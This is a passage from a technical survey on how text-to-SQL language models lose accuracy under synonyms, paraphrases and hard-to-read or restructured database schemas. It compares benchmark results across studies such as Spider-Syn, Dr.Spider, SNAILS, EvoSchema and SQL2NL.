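Strictly speaking, only the synonyms for stored values are terminology mismatches, though "abandoned" comes close. The overall Spider-DK score is therefore a poor measure of how much synonyms lower accuracy. RAT-SQL with BERT scored 73.3% exact-match accuracy on the original versions of the 535 questions and 40.9% on Spider-DK. On the modified questions alone, it scored 19.6%, with 41.1% for value synonyms and 3.9% for words that stand for two columns.

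IRNet is weaker than RAT-SQL with BERT on Spider but scored slightly higher on value synonyms, at 42.4%. It could use ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, to recognise synonyms for countries, states and cities. This did not help with the simple inferences, where IRNet scored 4.6%.

### Nine ways to alter a question

Spider-Syn mostly replaces single words and short phrases, but people reword whole sentences. *Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of teachers "whose hometown" is a certain place. Replacing one word produces "whose birthplace", but a person might equally write "who were born in", which has no noun to match to a column.

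To find out what people do, Chang and colleagues gave crowdworkers 100 Spider questions to rephrase, with a short description of each database but no schema. Only 270 of the 500 results kept the original meaning. The researchers sorted these into nine categories, used them as examples for a language model that wrote many more, and had people with SQL expertise check the output. Each category became a test that pairs the questions before and after the change. (Dr.Spider has eight further tests, which alter the database or the query.)

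The scores below are execution accuracy for PICARD, the best system on Spider at the time. It combines a 3-billion-parameter language model with a parser that rejects invalid SQL.

| Test | Example of the change | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-synonym | "the highest number of" → "the most" | 953 | 72.6% | 66.3% |
| Keyword-carrier | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 399 | 85.0% | 82.7% |
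| Column-synonym | "whose hometown is not" → "who were not born in" | 563 | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| Column-carrier | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 579 | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Column-attribute | "the greatest number of year" → "the longest" | 119 | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Column-value | "own cats as pets" → "own cats" | 304 | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| Value-synonym | "10 flights" → "ten flights" | 506 | 72.5% | 53.0% |
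| Multitype | several of the above at once | 1,351 | 74.4% | 57.1% |
| Others | none of the above | 2,819 | 79.6% | 78.3% |

The last test is a control that rewords the question but keeps the words that point to columns, values and operations. It lowered PICARD's score by only 1.3 points, while using a synonym for a column lowered it by 13.8. PICARD therefore had much more trouble with changes in vocabulary than with rewording itself.

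The largest loss, 22.0 points, came from questions that imply a column through a phrase such as "which teachers" instead of naming it. A person who asks this presumably wants the teachers' names. The German students in the study by Dörschner and colleagues often left out the column in the same way, so this result matters for real use.

Synonyms for stored values came second, at 19.5 points. Like most leading systems of the time, PICARD found values by comparing strings. Chang and colleagues tested the same 3-billion-parameter model with and without this step. String matching raised accuracy on the altered value questions from 35.8% to 46.4%, so it helped even though it could not handle every difference in wording.

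### What LLMs still lose

Researchers still test new systems on the three Spider variants, as in *Text2SQL-Flow* (2025), but they now prefer to score queries by their results. One reason, according to *SQL-of-Thought* (2025), is that LLMs often name the results of subqueries, which makes exact match an unreliable measure of whether a query is right.

*OmniSQL* (2025) tested more than twenty LLMs on all three sets. It used test-suite accuracy for Spider, Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic, which requires the right result on several versions of the database, and ordinary execution accuracy for Spider-DK.

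| Model | Spider (dev) | Spider-Syn | Gap (points) | Spider-Realistic | Spider-DK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.9% | 59.6% | 11.3 | 66.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.4% | 62.9% | 9.5 | 67.5% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.1% | 64.4% | 8.7 | 67.9% | 72.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.3% | 61.7% | 10.6 | 64.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 77.7% | 69.9% | 7.8 | 72.4% | 78.3% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 80.9% | 69.7% | 11.2 | 78.1% | 76.1% |

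These models lost 8 to 11 points on Spider-Syn, compared with 21.5 for RAT-SQL with BERT, so between a third and a half of the old gap remained. This comparison is rough because the older figure is for exact match. The Spider-Realistic scores are more comparable because both sets come from running the queries. On that benchmark, RAT-SQL with BERT scored 10.2 points lower than on the development set, GPT-4o 4.4 points lower and DeepSeek-V3 5.2 points lower, so about half the gap remained. All the general-purpose models in the table date from 2024, so the gap could well be smaller for the frontier models of 2026.

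*OmniSQL* introduces a family of models of the same name, trained on 2.5 million machine-written examples. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 81.2% on Spider and 69.7% on Spider-Syn, compared with 73.4% and 63.1% for the model from which it started. Training improved both scores but widened the gap between them from 10.3 points to 11.5. The paper describes these models as robust, which is true of their scores on the altered questions but not of the drop in accuracy from the original questions.

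*SQLoom* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. Its model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, reached 88.7% on Spider's development set and lost at most 0.6 points on any of the three variants. The agent-based systems used for comparison, which call an LLM several times per question, lost 8.9 points on Spider-Syn and 8.8 to 12.1 on Spider-DK. During training, the model learned to prefer the SQL fragment that fits a phrase over a similar wrong one, such as a neighbouring column. It also trained on a corrected and expanded version of Spider's own training questions, and in the last stage of training each question came with three verified question-query pairs from the same database. The result shows that training can nearly eliminate the loss on these sets, but it is weaker evidence about a new database for which nobody has written examples.

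Some of the remaining gap may come from flaws in the tests. In questions about a database of world geography, Spider-Syn's annotators replaced "country" with "state" eleven times, and once replaced "greatest percentage of" with "most", although the largest percentage may not be the largest number. They also changed "dog" to "puppy" in a question about a database that lists "dog" as a type of pet but not "puppy". A model that took such a word literally would be marked wrong for a defensible reading.

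### Better word knowledge or familiar tests

LLMs may lose less than the older systems because their training gives them more information about word meanings. The clearest evidence is that BERT reduced RAT-SQL's gap from 29.1 points to 21.5, even though BERT came out before Spider-Syn and cannot have learned from it. IRNet's success with country names also supports this explanation, since an outside source of word knowledge helped specifically where the question used a synonym. LLMs have learned from far more text than BERT, so one would expect them to reduce the gap further.

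The competing explanation is that LLMs saw the tests during training. Spider has been public since 2018 and Spider-Syn since 2021. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of such exposure in GPT-3.5 by hiding a quarter of the column names in each table and asking the model to restore them. It restored 33.4% of the hidden names in Spider's databases but only 13.2% in Termite, a comparable set that the researchers wrote themselves and kept out of reach of search engines.

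GPT-3.5 also wrote better SQL for Spider than for Termite, although human annotators found the two sets about equally hard. It scored 90.1% for Spider and 74.0% for Termite on easy questions, and 48.8% and 28.3% on hard ones, but there was no difference on the hardest questions. When Ranaldi and colleagues removed the information about how tables connect, accuracy on easy questions fell by 12 points for Termite and not at all for Spider, as if the model could fill in the missing links from memory. The averages come from only 20 and 10 databases, and accuracy varies widely between databases, but the results make it likely that GPT-3.5 was trained on Spider.

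That would raise its score on Spider but not necessarily narrow the gap. A model that had memorized only the original questions would gain more on those than on the altered ones, which would widen the gap. The gap would narrow only if the model had also been trained on Spider-Syn, or had memorized the gold queries well enough to produce the right one from a reworded question. The second is possible because Spider and Spider-Syn share databases and queries. Ranaldi and colleagues did not test either explanation.

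*OmniSQL* suggests that Qwen2.5-Coder 32B and Llama 3.1 70B had trained on Spider's public training questions, because they beat GPT-4o on the standard benchmarks but not on specialised ones such as hospital records. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B has the smallest gap in the table above, which gives some support to exposure as an explanation. But Llama 3.1 70B has a larger gap than GPT-4 Turbo, so models suspected of training on Spider do not reliably have small gaps.

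The evidence favors word knowledge as the explanation for at least part of the narrowing, but exposure has probably raised scores on both the original and the altered questions by an unknown amount. A test like Termite, with a synonym version of each question and databases that no model has seen, would separate the two effects.

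## Databases whose own names are hard to read

Spider-Syn and similar tests change the question but not the schema. They also start from readable schemas, because abbreviated column names in Spider had been replaced with whole words. In a working database, the schema is often the source of difficulty. A user may ask about salaries in plain English, but the system still has to find a column with a name like `sal_amt`.

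Luoma and Kumar (2025), in *SNAILS*, measured how much hard-to-read names reduce accuracy. They gave nine real databases several alternative sets of names of varying readability and tested language models on the same questions with each set.

### Three grades of naturalness

Naturalness is how closely an identifier resembles ordinary words. Luoma and Kumar use three grades:

| Grade | What the identifier contains | Examples |
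|---|---|---|
| Regular | Complete English words, or acronyms in common use such as ID | `ModelYear`, `service_name` |
| Low | Abbreviations or rarer acronyms that a non-expert can usually work out | `AccountChk`, `RecvAsst` |
| Least | Abbreviations or acronyms that a non-expert cannot work out without documentation | `COGM_Act`, `DfltSlp` |

An accountant might recognise COGM as "cost of goods manufactured", but `Act` could still be short for account, actual or activity. In the payroll database, `sal_amt` and `eff_dt` would probably count as Low, because a newcomer could work them out with a little effort.

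The grades describe only how a name is written. A column called `label` is graded Regular because "label" is an English word, even if it is unclear what the column labels.

To grade names in bulk, the researchers trained classifiers, the best of which graded 89% of identifiers correctly. They ran one on SchemaPile, a collection of more than 22,000 real schemas. In 32% of the schemas, at least a tenth of the identifiers were graded Least. In about 5,000, Low and Least identifiers together outnumbered Regular ones. Most real schemas are therefore fairly readable, but a large minority are not. Spider and BIRD contain a higher share of readable names than SchemaPile does.

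### Nine databases under four sets of names

Six of the nine databases come from the US National Park Service and record plants, wildlife and fire management. The others cover vehicle safety, school performance in New York State, and an imaginary company's business records, which the software maker SAP uses for training. The smallest database has 13 tables. The SAP database has 2,588 tables and 90,477 columns, so the researchers had to cut it down to fit it in a prompt.

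They wrote 503 questions and gold queries by hand. None had been published before, so the models could not have memorized them, as they may have memorized Spider's. The databases were already public.

For each identifier, the researchers prepared equivalents at the other two grades. The column name `VegHeight`, which is Low, became `vegetation_height` at the Regular grade and `VgHt` at the Least grade. Each database then had four versions of its schema: one with the original names, one with all Regular names, one with all Low names and one with all Least names.

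The researchers put the substitute names in the prompt and left the databases unchanged. The model wrote its query with the substitute names, and a program translated them back before running the query, so `AVG(VgHt)` became `AVG(VegHeight)`. The question, the data, the table structure and the gold query all stayed the same. Comparing a readable database with a different, unreadable one would have been much weaker, because the two would also have differed in size and subject.

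But making names more readable can also add information. In an example from ADALab, the research group behind the study, the SAP table `ADOC` becomes `invoice_history`. No reader could infer that phrase from the four letters, and the renaming program used the database's documentation to expand such names. Part of the Regular version's advantage therefore comes from information that the original schema did not contain.

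However, GPT-3.5 wrote the abbreviations, and they may not resemble the ones real database designers use. *Columbo* (2025), which expands abbreviated column names, criticises an earlier dataset for unrealistic examples such as "r" for "area" and "mmj" for "medical". GPT-3.5 worked from sample abbreviations and produced more plausible names than these, but the Least versions are still partly artificial.

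### Counting the right identifiers

Besides execution accuracy, Luoma and Kumar measured schema linking directly, by checking which identifiers each query used. For a single query, recall is the share of the gold query's identifiers that also appear in the generated query:

QueryRecall = |G ∩ P| / |G|,

where G is the set of table and column names in the gold query and P is the set in the generated one.

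The correct query for the payroll question, "who's making the most in sales right now?", uses nine names. Three are tables (`EMP`, `DEPT`, `PAY`) and six are columns (`nm`, `emp_no`, `dept_cd`, `dept_nm`, `sal_amt`, `eff_dt`). Three faulty queries would score as follows:

| Generated query | Gold identifiers used | Recall | Answer (correct: Banerjee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores both the department and the date | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | Lindqvist |
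| Ignores only the date | 8 of 9 | 0.89 | Ortiz |
| Uses everything but sorts from lowest to highest | 9 of 9 | 1.00 | Ortiz |

High recall therefore doesn't guarantee a right answer. Recall measures only whether the model found the necessary tables and columns, the step that unreadable names should make harder. It ignores extra identifiers because many are harmless.

A second measure applies to one identifier across all the questions:

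IdentifierRecall = I_match / I_gold,

where I_gold is the number of gold queries that contain the identifier and I_match is the number of times the model correctly used it. If ten gold queries needed `eff_dt` and the model used it correctly in six of them, the score for `eff_dt` would be 0.6. With this measure, the researchers could compare identifiers of different grades within the original schemas.

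### What unreadable names cost

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Phind-CodeLlama, a 34-billion-parameter variant of Meta's Code Llama. They gave each model the column names and types, without descriptions or sample rows. They also tested two multi-step systems, DIN-SQL and CodeS.

For every model, query recall fell by about 20 percent when the names changed from Regular or Low to Least. The difference between Regular and Low was much smaller. Models could mostly handle abbreviations that a person could guess, but had trouble with names that a person would need the documentation to understand.

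Execution accuracy also fell with less natural names. Luoma and Kumar measured this with Kendall correlation, which compares how two quantities rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no association. The correlation between a query's correctness and the naturalness of its identifiers was 0.09 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.19 for both Phind-CodeLlama and CodeS. The share of Least identifiers had a somewhat stronger association with correctness, between −0.15 and −0.22 depending on the model.

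These correlations are weak, although they are very unlikely to be due to chance. They are compatible with a 20 percent fall in recall, because whether a query is right also depends on many other things, such as the number of joins and the calculation required. A system may correctly answer a question that needs one column from one table whatever the names are, and may get a difficult calculation wrong even if every name is clear.

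Renaming does not help every database. Luoma and Kumar give each schema a combined score from 0 to 1, a weighted average of its grades in which 1 means that every name is Regular. Making all names Regular improved execution accuracy for databases that originally scored below 0.69, while those with more natural names did not benefit. With only nine databases, the threshold is a rough guide. Three of them show the pattern for query recall:

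| Database | Regular | Low | Least | Recall after making all names Regular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific island birds | 65% | 22% | 13% | little to gain |
| Vehicle safety | 42% | 34% | 24% | higher for every model |
| SAP training company | 24% | 49% | 27% | clearly higher for every model |

Averaged over all nine databases, GPT-4o and Gemini gained nothing in recall from the change to Regular names, even though they gained on the less readable ones. An average over mostly readable schemas can thus hide a real problem in a particular database. (The differences between models bear on the question of model size, which a later section takes up.)

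The extra steps in DIN-SQL and CodeS did not remove the effect either. Both systems first select the part of the schema that looks relevant, and unreadable names made this selection worse, especially for CodeS.

Some models also tended to drop the word "table" from identifiers, writing `employee` instead of `table_employee`. When a name contained a space, they often replaced the space with an underscore or ran the words together. These mistakes usually produce a name that doesn't exist, so they rarely cause silent errors, unlike a wrong choice between two cryptic columns.

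### Readable names without changing the database

Renaming the columns of a database in use is rarely practical, because every program and report that refers to the old names would break. Luoma and Kumar suggest a natural view instead. A view is a stored query that behaves like a table, and it can present existing columns under new names. For the payroll database, one might be:

```sql
CREATE VIEW salary_history AS
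SELECT emp_no  AS employee_number,
       sal_amt AS salary_amount,
       eff_dt  AS effective_date
FROM PAY;
```

The language model receives only the view's names and writes its query against `salary_history`. The database translates the query back to the original names. The payroll software continues to use `PAY` and needs no changes.

The researchers built such views for their own databases. Luoma's *Schema Naming Assessments for Improved LLM-Based SQL Inference* makes their code available. The code grades the identifiers of an existing database and uses the database's documentation to propose new names. After a person reviews the grades, the code generates the SQL for the views. A company that can't add views could have a separate program swap the names in the prompt and in the finished query, as the experiment did.

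One advantage of readable column names is that they add little to the prompt. The usual alternative, attaching a description or sample values to each column, makes the prompt much longer when there are thousands of columns. A readable name conveys some of the same information in a few more letters.

But a name can be readable and still unhelpful. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) describes a database of chemical compounds in which a column called `label` records whether a molecule causes cancer. The model wrote a wrong query when asked about carcinogenic compounds, but a correct one after the researchers renamed the column to `carcinogenic_flag` and the table to `Chem_Molecules`. The name `label` already had the best grade under the SNAILS definitions, so a tool that looks only for abbreviations would not have renamed it.

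*EGREFINE* (2026) addresses this by having a language model propose several names for a column. The system then looks for the names that give the highest execution accuracy and applies them through views. Execution accuracy is a better criterion than how natural a name looks, but measuring it requires test questions.

### What newer tests add

The models tested in *SNAILS* are now old, and ADALab notes that the more recent and capable of them were less sensitive to naming. The losses could well be smaller for 2026 frontier models, but the newer studies do not establish whether they are.

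*SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. It abbreviated names in BIRD, such as `WaterTemperature` to `WtTp`, and tested DIN-SQL and two other multi-step systems, MAC-SQL and CHESS. Heavy abbreviation lowered execution accuracy by up to 17%. This extends the finding to a standard benchmark and more elaborate systems, but not to newer models, because all three systems ran on GPT-4o. An earlier experiment, cited in *Columbo*, found that abbreviated column names lowered text-to-SQL performance by 10.54%.

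Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, did use a recent frontier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but for a different purpose. Their agent reads business terms from a semantic layer, a maintained set of business definitions between the user and the tables. A translation tool turns a request in those terms into SQL, and the agent can see the real table and column names only in that tool's output.

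When the researchers removed the tool, the agent had to guess those names. On the original databases it still completed 76.8% of the tasks, because the names closely resembled the business terms and the agent may also have known these public schemas from training. The researchers then replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code such as `c_06e4c`, and success without the tool fell to 22.2%.

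That is a much larger drop than in *SNAILS*, but the two are not comparable because the models in *SNAILS* could see the unreadable names, while this agent could not see any. The result mainly shows how far a capable model can get by guessing when a schema uses predictable names.

In a part of the experiment more relevant to natural views, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translation tool with a simple lookup that returned the table and column behind each business term. Agents with the lookup outperformed those with the tool in all eight combinations of model and database type, including those with coded names, and significantly so in six. Meaningless identifiers seem manageable once the model has a reliable definition of each one.

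### Renaming compared with restructuring

Two databases can hold the same information but differ in structure as well as in names. One designer may store salaries in the employee table, while another puts them in a separate table. If a system does worse on the second database, the cause may be the structure rather than the names.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSchema*, tested the two kinds of change separately. They kept BIRD's questions, made ten types of change to its schemas, such as renaming columns and splitting or merging tables, and updated the gold queries to match. The new names were similar in meaning to the old ones and just as readable. For example, `SEX` became `Gender`. The renaming tests therefore measure the effect of replacing one clear word with another, not the effect of cryptic abbreviations.

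The scores below are execution accuracy. The two smaller models had been trained on BIRD's original training questions, which helps explain why they beat the GPT models on the unchanged schemas.

| Change to the schema | Code Llama 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 55% | 44% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 49% | 43% | 45% |
| Tables renamed | 56% | 52% | 43% | 47% |
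| Irrelevant tables added | 40% | 37% | 44% | 48% |
| Tables split | 38% | 40% | 40% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 42% | 37% | 45% |

Renaming lowered each model's score by between zero and six points. Splitting tables lowered Code Llama's score by 20 points and Llama 3's by 15, but did not change GPT-4's. The number of usable questions varies from 1,068 for the original schemas to 569 for merged tables, so differences of two or three points mean little.

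The small models scored lower when given irrelevant tables because they had learned to join every table in the prompt. During training, they had received only the tables that each question needed. When Zhang and colleagues added altered schemas to the training data, Code Llama's score with irrelevant tables rose from 40% to 58%. Its score on split tables rose less, from 38% to 46%, so the habit learned in training does not fully explain that problem.

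Renaming looks more harmful in a smaller check by human judges, on 200 examples of each kind. GPT-4 fell from 62% to 57% with renamed columns, and by the same amount with split tables. Code Llama lost 8 points with renamed columns and 17 with split tables. Five points is ten questions, so the GPT-4 figures are too imprecise to rank the two changes. For the small models, changes in structure appear to matter more than changes in wording under both scoring methods.

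The models also received only the relevant part of the schema, except in the test with irrelevant tables. In a full database with hundreds of columns, they would have more names to choose from, so renaming would probably reduce accuracy more.

Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, studied structure with more recent models. They started with a description of a social media platform that covered its accounts, channels and video clips but didn't specify any tables, and derived ten database designs that hold the same information. One design gives streamers their own table, while another keeps all accounts in one table, with a column that records which of them are streamers. The researchers filled all ten databases with the same data and asked the same 15 questions of each, then repeated the process for a retail business.

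A model that understood the question and every schema would return the same answer from all ten databases. The table gives the average share of questions on which the answers from two different designs matched:

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The retail questions were less ambiguous, and some of the models were newer versions, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

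Many of the errors involved a distinction that one database design makes with separate tables and another makes with values in a column. When asked which streamers had hosted the most live streams, Gemini answered correctly from a database with a separate table for live streams. It answered incorrectly from a database that mixed live streams with other live content, putting an empty value at the top of the list with 2,000 streams. In another case, the question was about all creators, but a model joined the table of streamers, which includes only some creators, and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843. All the names involved were readable, but the models overlooked what the structure implied.

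These percentages measure consistency, not accuracy, since a model could give the same wrong answer ten times. They also include disagreements with other causes. One question asked how many clips came from each live stream but didn't specify whether to list streams with none, and the table structure influenced how Claude interpreted it. DeepSeek once wrote a correct query for one design and a wrong one for another, although the relevant tables were identical. Kanchinadam and colleagues ran each question only once per design, so they could not separate such random variation from the effect of the schema.

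GPT-4's steady 47% in *EvoSchema* does not necessarily contradict these findings. A model's average can stay the same on a new schema if it gains as many right answers as it loses. Comparing individual answers reveals such changes.

Disagreement fell to about 10% when the models received the original description of the retail domain and an explanation of each design. A natural view that only renames columns would not supply this information, because it keeps the structure of the underlying tables.

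### Columns that only the company understands

Renaming or explaining a schema requires someone who knows what its columns mean. *Unveiling Challenges for LLMs in Enterprise Data Engineering* (Bodensohn, Brackmann and colleagues, 2025) studies data from a company that uses SAP's business software, where this knowledge is not always available.

The study covers 100 widely used tables from the thousands in the company's system. Half of these tables have 46 or more columns, and on average 43% of the cells are empty. The column names include `KUNNR`, `STLNR` and `LAND1`, and many of the values are codes that are just as hard to read.

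In this test, the models chose the meaning of each column from a list, with entries such as "Product Cost Collector", rather than writing SQL. The results are relevant to systems that write SQL, because those systems need the same knowledge for schema linking, but they do not translate directly into execution accuracy. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the correct labels that it found. SportsTables is a public dataset of sports statistics.

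| Model | SportsTables, names hidden | SportsTables, names shown | SAP data, names hidden | SAP data, names shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

In the SAP data, column names were the most useful clue, even though they were cryptic. The models could identify almost nothing without them, but performance barely changed when the researchers kept the names and removed every value from the tables. When a model cannot interpret a column's name, a few sample rows are therefore not a reliable way to work out its meaning, at least in data like these.

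Besides struggling with hard-to-read names, the models did worse on wider tables. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.52 when it labelled one column at a time with the full table as context. A model from 2026 might do considerably better on the standard columns, whose names are the same for every SAP customer and appear in public documentation.

Models scored poorly on columns that customers had added themselves. Given the full list of 5,089 possible meanings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.15, GPT-4o 0.03 and Llama 3.1 0.01. SAP's software lets each company extend the standard tables and create its own, and Bodensohn and colleagues found thousands of such tables in real systems. Companies rarely document these additions in public, if they document them at all.

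Suppose the payroll office had added a column `flg3` to `EMP` and set it to 1 for anyone whose raise still needs approval. More training on public text could not teach a model this rule, because only the office's staff know it. The program that builds natural views couldn't find a better name either, since it relies on documentation that nobody has written. Someone in the office would first have to explain the column.

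Companies sometimes also use a standard column for their own purposes. A model may then correctly recognise the name from SAP's public documentation and still retrieve the wrong data. A careful system can treat a cryptic name as a sign that it may be guessing, but here the name looks familiar and the query would run without an error.

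## Rewording a question while keeping the database's terms

"How many employees does each department have?" and "For each department, what is the number of employees?" mean the same thing and use the same terms. A system that links words to columns correctly should answer both. In the control test by Chang and colleagues, rewording that kept the important words lowered PICARD's accuracy by only 1.3 points. But *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025) reports losses of 10 to 20 points for LLMs on questions that were also meant to stay close to the schema.

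### Questions written from the gold query

In their method, SQL2NL, the researchers give a language model a gold query and the database schema, and ask it for ten different questions that describe what the query does and returns. They instruct the model to vary phrasing, structure and wording but keep all the questions logically equivalent. The prompt does not include the benchmark's own question. Because the model sees which tables and columns the query uses, the researchers expected the new questions to match the schema better than the originals and so cause fewer linking errors.

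They drew 1,000 examples at random from Spider's development set, which gave 10,000 paraphrases, and tested four general-purpose models. The scores are execution accuracy.

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Gap (points) | Share of starting score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 | 16% |
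| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 | 32% |

The smallest Llama model lost almost a third of its starting score, while the 70B and 405B versions lost the same share as each other.

In their survey, Dave and colleagues write that the SQL2NL prompt forbids schema identifiers. The published prompt has no such rule, so the paraphrases can use the schema's own words. Such a rule would make SQL2NL another test of terminology mismatch, like the synonym tests on Spider.

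The paraphrases aren't informal either. They average 15.0 words and punctuation marks, compared with 12.4 for the original Spider questions, and their sentence structure is slightly more complex. The German students in the study by Dörschner and colleagues wrote fewer than ten words on average. SQL2NL therefore tests how models handle questions reworded as other complete sentences, and its figures don't carry over to the short, incomplete questions that people often type.

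### Paraphrases that leave something out

The gaps measure the effect of wording only if the new questions mean the same as the old ones. To check this, Safarzadeh and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The average score for Spider was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.44. After experts annotated examples, the researchers treated any score above 0.6 as a faithful paraphrase, and more than 98% of the questions scored above that.

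Such a similarity score can miss a small omission that changes the correct SQL. One original question asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries. The paper gives "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" as an equivalent. This paraphrase doesn't ask for IDs, so a sensible model would probably return only names and counts. Execution accuracy would count that answer as wrong because the gold query also returns the IDs. Another original question asks who made the car from the earliest year and what that year was. None of the five paraphrases printed for it asks for the year.

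The vocabulary sometimes changes too. In one example, stadiums with a certain capacity became stadiums "that can accommodate between 5000 and 10000 people". Deng and colleagues used almost the same phrase in Spider-Realistic specifically to remove the column name.

Leaving out information can reduce accuracy far more than replacing words. *GLARE* (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned for questions about how a machine-learning system makes its predictions, on seven kinds of altered wording. Synonyms did not lower its score. Deleting words lowered it the most, with only 42.6% of answers correct. The model had presumably learned most of the vocabulary of that narrow domain, but it could not recover a condition missing from the question.

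Safarzadeh and colleagues propose a correction for imperfect paraphrases:

A_true = A_para ± (1 − CS) · A_para,

where A_para is accuracy on the paraphrases and CS is a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how well they preserve the meaning. The result depends heavily on the choice of CS. With 0.98, the share of questions that passed the threshold, Llama 3.3 70B's score of 66.9% has a margin of 1.3 points. With 0.81, the average similarity, the margin is 12.7 points, more than the entire loss. Neither value is quite the right one, because neither shows how many paraphrases still require exactly what the gold query returns.

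The losses are also concentrated in queries with an ORDER BY clause. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on these queries fell from 74.8% to 46.8%, while accuracy on all others fell from 77.8% to 72.5%. Sorted queries were 22% of the set but account for about 60% of the lost answers. The researchers attribute the pattern to structural complexity, but accuracy on nested queries, which are also complex, fell only 12.7 points, compared with 9.9 for the rest.

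Another possible reason is that a description of a query can easily leave out the sort order. Suppose the gold query lists everyone in the payroll database from highest to lowest salary. "What does each employee earn?" sounds complete but doesn't specify the order, so a strict comparison of the results would fail.

One finding counts against lost information as the main explanation. Safarzadeh and colleagues compared the tables and columns in each generated query with those in the gold query, and found relatively fewer missing or extra ones after paraphrasing. If the paraphrases had dropped many requested columns, the failed queries should be missing more columns than before. However, the measure divides the rate of missing or extra items among failed queries by the rate among successful ones, so it can fall simply because successful queries differ from the gold query more often.

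Missing details may also explain why PICARD lost so little accuracy on Chang and colleagues' control questions. SQL experts had checked those questions, and PICARD had trained on Spider, so it had probably learned which columns a Spider answer usually contains. An LLM without that training has to infer the columns from the question alone. *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (2024) found that on the Dr.Spider tests, ChatGPT, used without Spider examples, was more vulnerable to reformulated questions than any of the trained systems in the comparison.

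### When a second wording works

A model that fails on one paraphrase often succeeds on another. Safarzadeh and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini each original question ten times and, separately, ten paraphrases of that question once each. They estimated how often at least one of K attempts was right.

| Attempts (K) | Same original question | Different paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
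| 2 | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 84.6% |

The original wording scored nearly nine points higher than the paraphrases when the model had one attempt, but the paraphrases scored higher when it had ten. In just over half of the failures on paraphrases, the model wrote the correct query when given another wording, so it was able to produce the SQL. Repeating the original question recovered only about a fifth of the failures, which suggests that random variation accounts for a small part of the difference.

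The model may be sensitive to harmless changes of wording, or some of the ten paraphrases may have omitted something that the others included. Either explanation would fit the pattern, and in either case a user who gets an odd answer would probably gain more from rephrasing the question than from resubmitting it. However, users may not be able to tell when an answer is wrong, since they don't have the gold query that the experiment used to recognise a success.

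### Each model answered its own paraphrases

In the SQL2NL experiment, each model answered paraphrases it had written itself, so Llama 3.1 8B and the 70B model were tested on different paraphrases. A weaker model may well write vaguer or less accurate descriptions of SQL, which would make its questions harder for any model to answer correctly. The paper gives similarity scores for each dataset but not for each model, so they don't show whether this happened.

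The 70B model kept 87% of its starting score and the 8B model kept 68%. The two models could still have been equally sensitive to wording if roughly one in five of the small model's paraphrases had been faulty in a way that the large model's were not. Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth instead suggest that the small model has less capacity for the complex mappings the task requires.

A follow-up study, *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026), tested six models on the same questions. GPT-5 wrote ten paraphrases of each question, and the researchers ranked them by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original, measured by the changes needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's. On Spider, all six models lost accuracy even on the first-ranked paraphrases, which were closest to the original, and by ranks 8 to 10 the losses exceeded 10 to 15 points.

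The researchers then repeated the Spider test for three models, with Llama 4 Maverick as the writer. These are the scores for the most distant paraphrases:

| Model | Original questions | Rank 10 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 77.1% | 69.1% | 7.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 68.4% | 8.0 |
| o3-mini | 76.4% | 70.2% | 6.2 |

On the same questions, the 20-billion-parameter model lost no more than the 70-billion-parameter one. This is a reason to doubt that the 20-point gap is typical of small models, but the result may not apply to Llama 3.1 8B, which was not tested and is older and less than half the size of gpt-oss-20B. A later section examines the causes of such differences.

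### Evidence that sentence structure matters

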